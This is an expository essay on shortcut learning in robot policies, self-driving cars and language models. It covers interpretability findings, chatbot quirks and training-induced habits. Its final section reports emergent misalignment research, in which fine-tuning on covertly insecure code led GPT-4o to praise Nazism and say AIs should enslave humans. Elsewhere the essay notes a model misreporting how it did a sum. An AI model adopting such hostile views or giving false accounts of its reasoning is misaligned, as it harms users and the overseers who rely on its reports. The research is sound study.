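OpenVLA-OFT's fairly good score for new wording is misleading. With no instruction, it did about as well as usual on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, in which the robot puts groceries in a basket. When the researchers named a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of butter, success fell almost to zero, and the arm generally fetched the original item. In training, the scene alone had been enough to identify the task, so the network had little need to learn from the words. In another group, several tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Rewording reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on that group to 53.2 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for the groceries.

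The wording of instructions still has some influence. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of change, and average success fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its normal success under most changes of wording, but only 0.4 per cent when the instruction included distracting text. Several other models kept more than 60 per cent in that test. Distracting text could not have caused so complete a failure in a network that made no use of the text.

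Newer models do better, but unevenly. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time when objects looked different and 96.4 per cent when the wording changed, but only 26.6 per cent when objects swapped places and 26.0 per cent when the task itself changed. A method for steering the policy raised the last two figures to 45.6 and 52.1 per cent. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy scored zero on all five tasks in which two objects had swapped places, and still scored zero after extra reinforcement learning. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) did better, succeeding on 87.8 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus tests, against 98.2 per cent on the original tasks, but changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remained a weakness.

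### Several changes at once

Instructions can interact too. In one of the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do the first and then the second. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) reports a similar problem on a physical robot, where rewording an instruction reduced performance far more on tasks that combined skills than on single-skill tasks.

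Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If two changes caused failures independently, the success rate under both would be the product of the success rates under each. For example, the model succeeded 71.75 per cent of the time with a new layout and 57.30 per cent with a new viewpoint, so the expected rate with both would be 41.1 per cent.

| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Product | Both together |
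|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and viewpoint | 71.75 | 57.30 | 41.1 | 35.95 |
| Background and viewpoint | 85.75 | 57.30 | 49.1 | 37.70 |
| Background and image noise | 85.75 | 71.50 | 61.3 | 51.05 |
| Layout and lighting | 71.75 | 82.10 | 58.9 | 57.20 |
| Viewpoint and starting pose | 57.30 | 39.10 | 22.4 | 19.05 |

The result was below the product for all 15 pairs, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant by the researchers' test. Changing the background alone barely lowers the success rate, but it lowers it by nearly 20 points when the viewpoint has also changed.

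Averages cannot identify individual interaction failures. To find them, a tester has to run the same starting set-up under each change separately and then under all the changes together. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) did this for six models, using 400 starting set-ups at each of three levels of severity. The six changes affected the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the accuracy of the arm's movements and the wording. The next table gives some of the results as percentages of the 400 set-ups.

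| Model and severity | Survived every change alone, failed under all six | Failed at least one change alone, survived all six |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75 | 8.75 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5 | 13.75 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25 | 13.25 |

The middle column counts interaction failures as defined earlier, each with an order between two and six. They made up three quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures under the mild combination, so testing each change separately would have given no warning of most of that model's failures. The last column is more surprising, and may arise because two changes sometimes cancel out, as opposite pushes do in a weighted sum. For OpenVLA-OFT the two columns are almost equal, so a tester who looked only at averages would have concluded that combining the changes made no difference.

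Some of these switches may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA and π0.5 choose their movements partly at random. The same set-up can succeed once and fail the next time. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests and found similar totals, but random switching would also produce similar totals. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA don't have this randomness, so their results are stronger evidence.

They also found that set-ups that fail under one change tend to fail under others. By itself, that overlap should make the success rate under two changes higher than the product of the rates under each change alone. The shortfalls from that product that Fei and colleagues measured therefore probably understate how much the changes interact.

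### Breaking a shortcut

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, traced shortcuts like these to the way people collect robot data. A large collection usually combines many smaller ones, each from a single laboratory with its own cameras, tables and tasks. The view alone can identify the laboratory, and so the likely task. In a simulation, three models trained on such a collection were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead reached for a can of Coke, as in a task from a different part of the collection.

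The researchers measured how closely the view and the task go together on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For two equally large sets of data with no views or tasks in common, the score is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one view and one task, C is 0 and the score is 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, each of these contributes 2 bits. C is then 8, and the score is one third. Variety inside each set weakens the link, but the view still reveals which set an example came from. Only overlap between the sets can remove that clue.

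They tested this on a real robot arm controlled by π0. In training, camera position A always went with one instruction and camera position B with another. When they swapped the pairs, the robot succeeded only 20 per cent of the time and often carried out the task that had been paired with that camera position in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Each camera position now went with two possible tasks, so the network had to use the instruction to choose between them. Success on the swapped pairs rose to 75 per cent, and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera position also raised success, from 20 to 55 per cent.

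More variety can worsen performance if it creates new pairings. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

Varied training data also tends to help only with the conditions the designers thought to vary. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations with different viewpoints, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and added objects. Success under new viewpoints rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The extra data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success under new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

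### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis plan ahead, as Cruise's did, so their accidents are weak evidence about purely reactive systems, but they can still show what happens when a planner relies on a bad association. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a simple case in which a simulated robot plans its way across a grid but attaches a learned "fear" penalty to some squares. The robot can take a long detour even when a short, safe route is visible.

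On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo said the pickup was being towed improperly and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Recall After Two Separate Vehicles Hit The Same Truck* (2024), the tow truck's driver kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup in the same way. The damage was minor.

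The Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* quotes Waymo's explanation that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led the car to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* also describes the danger as a wrong prediction of another vehicle's motion. Normally, vehicles travel the way they face and towed vehicles follow in line. A pickup towed backwards and at an angle breaks both patterns, which may be why the prediction failed.

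The second collision is more telling than the first. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, whereas two human drivers might have made different mistakes. Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December, and KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* reported that up to 444 cars were affected.

Two years later, in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what is in front of them, and so many did this at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer. A test of one car at one dark junction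 would not have revealed this problem. It came from a cautious procedure and a limited number of staff, and there is no sign that a learned shortcut caused it.

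## Competing associations inside language models

A language model picks each word by adding up many learned influences, some of which favour different words. Robots and game-playing programs combine their cues in much the same way, but researchers have gone further in tracing the influences inside language models. In a few cases, they can identify the competing parts and change the model's answer by adjusting them.

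### From text to the next word

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons works on each position separately. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers it receives. The more strongly it responds, the more of its own fixed list of numbers it adds to a running total.

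At the end, the model compares the total at the last position with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary. A better match gives the token a higher score. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. An extra point, whether it comes from one neuron or from fifty, therefore multiplies a token's odds against any other token by about 2.7.

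A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". A single neuron may be part of many unrelated features.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a procedure like the one schoolchildren learn, which can add or subtract any two numbers, in four openly available models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far the probabilities shifted from the original prompt's answer towards the other prompt's answer.

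When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network raise the score of the answer. Researchers tested this circuit by setting everything outside it to average values. On problems the full model had solved, the circuit alone preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, mattered much.

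Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, to certain digits or to two identical numbers. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb.

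In a simplified version with three neurons, each neuron adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern. The probabilities are calculated as if these four answers were the only candidates for 226 − 68.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after dividing by 3 | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 22% |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
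| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8% |

No neuron promotes only 158, but it is the only answer that fits all three patterns. If the third neuron does not respond to this pair of numbers, 158 and 168 tie at 37 per cent.

Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence that real errors arise this way. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was weaker on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right. For instance, a neuron that responds to most even first numbers might not activate for "226 − 68 =". The difference in push was small, so it probably explains only part of the errors. A shortage of relevant heuristics did not seem to be the cause, since the failed problems had more relevant neurons on average.

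The evidence that the heuristics produce the right answers is stronger. When the researchers switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on the problems that type covers, and by less on other problems. The remaining heuristics still supported the correct answer. Switching off neurons from all the types relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more. Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training showed that the heuristics accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

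The researchers had to choose which patterns to look for, and could only choose ones that people recognise. The four models also represent a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit, as taught in school. Models that process each digit separately may do arithmetic differently.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format made a large difference to the models' accuracy on multiplication. The table shows the percentage of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right.

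| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

These models evidently don't convert every format to the same internal problem and then apply one reliable procedure. But they don't seem to use entirely separate mechanisms for each format either, because Naganna and colleagues found a small set of neurons that was important in all three. Removing those neurons ruined performance, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen ones had little effect.

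The researchers then took calculations that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, copying from runs with code or word problems into runs with symbols corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

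Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit. This is plausible, but the copying happens late in the network, where the neurons' activity already contains much of the answer. A successful repair therefore shows that the shared neurons can produce the right answer in either format, but not what went wrong earlier, which could be a mistake in reading the problem. The neurons' roles were also only roughly constant across formats. On average, 31 per cent fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, though the overlap between categories was well above chance.

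### A familiar name and a missing fact

Language models sometimes invent facts, and one cause appears to be a conflict between two learned responses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced this conflict in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model's neurons out of 30 million features, which are easier to interpret, and mapped how the active features affected one another on a given prompt. To test the map, they strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as predicted.

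The researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they presented this as an unfinished sentence, the model supplied "pickleball", since a sport usually comes next in such a sentence. When they asked it as a question to an assistant, the model apologised and named no sport. Features related to sport still favoured naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active by default when a person asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name makes them stronger.

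When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the features for known answers in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

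The model can answer wrongly when it recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, it responded that it could not name one. The "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

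As a made-up example, suppose "can't answer" starts with a strength of 1, a familiar name reduces that strength, and the model gives whichever competing response is stronger.

| Question | "Can't answer" | Best available answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 1.0 | 0.3 (a guess) | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 0.0 | 1.0 (a stored fact) | Basketball |
| Karpathy's paper | 0.2 | 0.4 (a guess) | A false title |

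The model's guess about Karpathy is hardly stronger than its guess about Batkin, but Karpathy's familiar name suppresses more of the refusal that would otherwise block the guess. The problem arises only when the name is familiar and the fact is missing, so testing people who are either famous or obscure would miss it. To prevent it, the suppression would have to depend on the requested fact as well as the name.

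Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of this mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are among the successes.

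### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, a harmless chatbot failure spread online, and many people could observe it for themselves. There is no seahorse emoji, but several chatbots repeatedly answered that there was and kept trying to produce it. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes GPT-5 offering a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and many other emoji, correcting itself after each. One user saw it go through hundreds. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a unicorn and then a wave. Google's AI Mode correctly answered that no such emoji exists.

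Neither part of a request for a seahorse emoji is difficult alone, since the chatbots that fail at it can describe a seahorse and produce a dolphin emoji. According to an explanation quoted in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the failure happens in the last step, where the model compares its running total with the stored list for each token. The total combines "seahorse" with "emoji", as it would combine "dolphin" with "emoji", but no token matches the result, so the highest-scoring token is only the closest one available.

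In a toy version with three numbers per token, the total for "seahorse emoji" is 2 for emoji, 1 for horse and 1 for sea. The model scores a token by multiplying each of these by the token's corresponding number and adding the results.

| Token | Emoji | Horse | Sea | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (does not exist) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Horse emoji | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Fish emoji | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
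| The word "seahorse" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the first row unavailable, the horse and the fish tie, and any small influence can decide between them. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model writes that the seahorse emoji is about to appear.
2. The output step selects the nearest existing emoji, such as a horse.
3. The horse is now part of the text, and the model responds to the mismatch with a correction.
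4. The correction again calls for a seahorse emoji, which leads back to the second step.

In this sequence, the first sign that the right emoji is missing is the wrong one appearing in the text. The chatbots' tendency to please the user, which Tangermann blames, might explain the first "yes", but not why the substitutes are so often horses and sea creatures, or why the model rejects them at once.

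The false belief has several possible sources. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who says that many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji and that one seems plausible because so many other sea animals have emoji. A formal proposal for one failed in 2018, and there is still no seahorse emoji. EmojiTerra's *Emoji 18.0* dates the latest release to 16 September 2026, and the Unicode Consortium's list of that version's nine additions does not include a seahorse.

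Newer models seem less likely to make the initial mistake. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an undated session, several models debated the question. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted that the emoji doesn't exist, while GPT-5 still answered that it does. The session is weak evidence about looping, because it was a single session with a yes-or-no vote and nobody asked the models to produce the emoji. A model that has learned this fact could still loop on another plausible symbol that doesn't exist.

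Models that write out long chains of reasoning also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* found more looping in smaller models and on harder problems. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced looping, but the underlying errors remained, and the models still wrote much more than they needed to.

### Grammar as a clue to the subject

In the robot experiments, the camera view could identify the task so reliably that the network hardly needed the instruction. The grammar of a question can become a similar shortcut feature. If most questions with a certain grammatical structure in the training data are about geography, that structure alone may lead the model to give a geographical answer.

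*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) shows that a model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but it has the same name and the same sequence of parts of speech.

To test the effect under controlled conditions, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion to 13 billion connection strengths, on artificial data that tied each subject area to its own sentence patterns. Accuracy fell to roughly half when a question about one subject used another subject's pattern. The models had learned the facts and seen the patterns in training, but not in that combination.

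Ordinary training data is more varied, so the artificial test probably exaggerates the problem. But the same kind of error also occurred in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick on questions from an existing collection of instructions. A benchmark whose questions follow the same patterns as the training data would not detect this error, because grammar and meaning would lead to the same answer.

### Sentences that should make no difference

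Irrelevant information can also make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added clauses to school mathematics problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. When told that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted five and answered 185. Across the models tested, such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

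Association is an obvious explanation for the mistake. In school math problems, nearly every number is needed for the answer, and a "but" followed by a smaller number often signals subtraction. These cues usually help, but here they led the models to subtract kiwis that Oliver had picked.

Adding unrelated text to a problem can make a model more likely to answer it wrongly. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search on a cheaper model to find distracting sentences, then added them to problems for stronger models. Adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. With a set of three distractions, the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, rose from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent.

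Even with the distractions, R1 solved more than 95 per cent of the problems. But a designer who tested the problems and the remark about cats separately would have missed the errors they caused together. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of newer models.

### Heuristics and general procedures

Some of the same research provides evidence that models also contain general procedures. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two main pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

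Each pathway supplies information the other lacks. The estimate can be wrong by up to 5 without affecting the answer, because only one number ending in 5 lies that close. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model's answer would be 10 too low. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not what they had observed inside it.

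The last-digit pathway is the first step of the school method of addition, though it looks like a rule of thumb, and the model uses it in so many settings that it is partway to being a general procedure. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a table of astronomical measurements, in a column of costs and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for instance, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

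Context can also change what a heuristic does. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" push the model towards writing 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model then uses the 9 as an intermediate result to reach 27. The model has to handle this conflict correctly whenever a sum is part of a longer calculation.

There is also evidence of intermediate steps outside arithmetic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". A direct association from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this two-step route.

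Claude 3.5 Haiku also prepares some words in advance. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, it activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit", and these influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. This limited form of planning towards a chosen word complicates any description of the network as purely reactive. It falls short of full lookahead, because nobody has shown the model predicting and judging the consequences of an action.

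As Rothschild recounts, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988, long before these experiments, that a system learning from statistical frequencies would fail to acquire the systematic rules that much of human thought requires. Small networks have since provided clear counterexamples. Nikankin and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learned a genuine algorithm for it. But they doubt that this result carries over to large general-purpose models and suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or design.

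Achievements in mathematics suggest that a system can rely on heuristics and still perform well. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search through possible proof steps and writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

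An Olympiad proof needs a series of correct steps that fit together, which a loose collection of one-step associations would be unlikely to produce unaided. But a system can find such a proof without getting every attempt right. If it gets a step right three times in four, its errors are independent, and a checker rejects every failure, the chance that ten attempts at that step all fail is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. Most of a language model's everyday answers aren't checked this way, and its errors are often not independent, because the same misleading combination of cues is present in each attempt.

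## How a trained habit spreads to other contexts

Training a language model to respond a certain way in one context often changes its responses in others. A chatbot uses the same connection strengths to tell a joke and to review a contract, so adjusting them during training on jokes can also change its reviews. Developers also reuse models' outputs as training data, which can pass a habit on to the models trained on them.

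### Why a reward affects other contexts

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives a simple model of the first route. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for whimsical metaphors, but only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) asks for a playful style. Every rewarded trial then contains two cues, the playful prompt and the general features that all conversations share. If the chatbot learns both cues equally fast, each gains half of the total associative strength, so the tendency to use whimsical metaphors is still half as strong when the playful prompt is absent.

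To prevent this spread, the developer would have to include ordinary conversations in training in which whimsy gets no reward. The general cue's association with whimsy would then fall to zero, and the playful prompt would take on the full strength of the association.

If training adds one point to a word's score in every context, the word's odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 in each. Its chance of appearing might go from 1 in 100 to about 2.7 in 100 in the context where the habit started, and from 1 in 10,000 to about 2.7 in 10,000 in another. The habit would grow in both contexts but remain far more common in the first.

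### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of such spread in a commercial product is the tendency of OpenAI's models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how this habit developed. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

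With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and mentions of creatures were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The published parts of Nerdy's system prompt contain instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor but do not mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

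Investigators compared responses to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the versions with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses, but a third of all goblin mentions appeared in other responses. They therefore tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Strengthening features shared by both contexts would produce this pattern, but OpenAI does not report examining the features.

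The company also described a loop that could strengthen the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the responses it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of these responses for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate example responses.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the word.

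A slight preference is enough to make a habit common if the loop repeats. If one response in 1,000 contains a goblin and each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, about one response in 18 will contain a goblin after ten rounds. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

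OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did despite never having a Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

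OpenAI did not measure how much each route contributed, and nobody outside the company can rerun the training to find out. It is also hard to tell how common such habits still are. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

### Goblins in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues reproduced the habit under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under that prompt and others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of responses under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under the others. For Llama, the figures were 60.1 and 50.5 per cent. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, the habit was mostly confined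 to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a chatbot plays when it has no special instructions. In their account, this persona influences the model's behaviour in every context. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona therefore changes responses everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt mainly changes responses to that prompt.

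To test this, researchers replaced some of a trained model's internal activity with activity from before the training. A habit that had spread widely depended more on activity at the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation, while one that had stayed narrow depended more on activity at the system prompt. In the conditioning example, the tokens correspond to the general cue and the system prompt corresponds to the playful prompt.

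The playful-mentor result is consistent with the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. It may also mean that goblins spread through ChatGPT more by the reuse of outputs than by direct transfer. However, small models that learned goblins by imitation are weak evidence about a large model that learned them through rewards.

Earlier training can make later habits spread further. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it under other prompts to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The gap in sycophancy rates between the training prompt and other prompts was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. Commercial chatbots go through many stages of training, so the order of the stages may matter.

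While training the model on a habit under one prompt, the researchers penalised any change in how it responded without a system prompt. This is similar to adding ordinary conversations to the training. In Qwen, the penalty cut the rate of goblins under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0 per cent.

Adding an instruction after training is less reliable. In another test, Qwen was trained to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered the acceptance rate to 26.2 per cent, whereas the original model accepted none with or without that prompt.

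### Old names for birds

Training a model on one habit sometimes changes seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the model gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through the examples, the model behaved as if it were in the 19th century on other subjects too. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

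Training a model to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made it respond as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The training had strengthened that model's features for Israel in general, but not its features for Israeli food. The effect is not limited to GPT-4.1, because some of the experiments also produced it in open models.

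Their explanation compares three ways of behaving: modern throughout, 19th-century throughout, and 19th-century only about birds. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only archaic names, so the training examples are strong evidence against the first. They fit the other two equally well, so which of those the model learns depends on how readily it could adopt each before training. The next table illustrates this with made-up numbers.

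| Behaviour | Weight before training | Chance of giving an old name | Relative weight after five old names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern throughout | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 19th-century throughout | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 19th-century only about birds | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

Each old name multiplies the weight of both 19th-century behaviours, the broad and the narrow, by 100 relative to the modern one. Because both increase by the same factor, the broad behaviour keeps 1,000 times the weight of the narrow one, no matter how many old names are added. Similarly, adding more levels with the coin at the end could not separate "go to the coin" from "go to the end".

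Before the habit was trained, GPT-4.1 was plausibly already more likely to sound 19th-century on every topic than only about birds, because its original training data contained many 19th-century speakers and presumably nobody who sounded that way only about birds. The broad behaviour may also require a smaller change to the network. In related research on harmful medical advice, models that gave bad advice only on medicine needed larger changes to their connection strengths than broadly misbehaving models that fitted the data equally well.

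Betley and colleagues say parts of this are speculative, and they stress that explaining a result afterwards differs from predicting it. They offer no general theory of which small datasets will have which broad effects, and they think one may be hard to find.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The same research group had reported a more worrying example in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks. But it also acted against people's interests in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave dangerous advice, praised Nazi ideology and said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

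In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a narrow task and asked it eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time.

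The controls suggest which part of the training mattered:

| Training examples | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance for teaching | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No |
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | Yes |

Insecure code produced the effect only when the assistant included the flaws without the user's consent, as a malicious assistant would. The researchers therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content.

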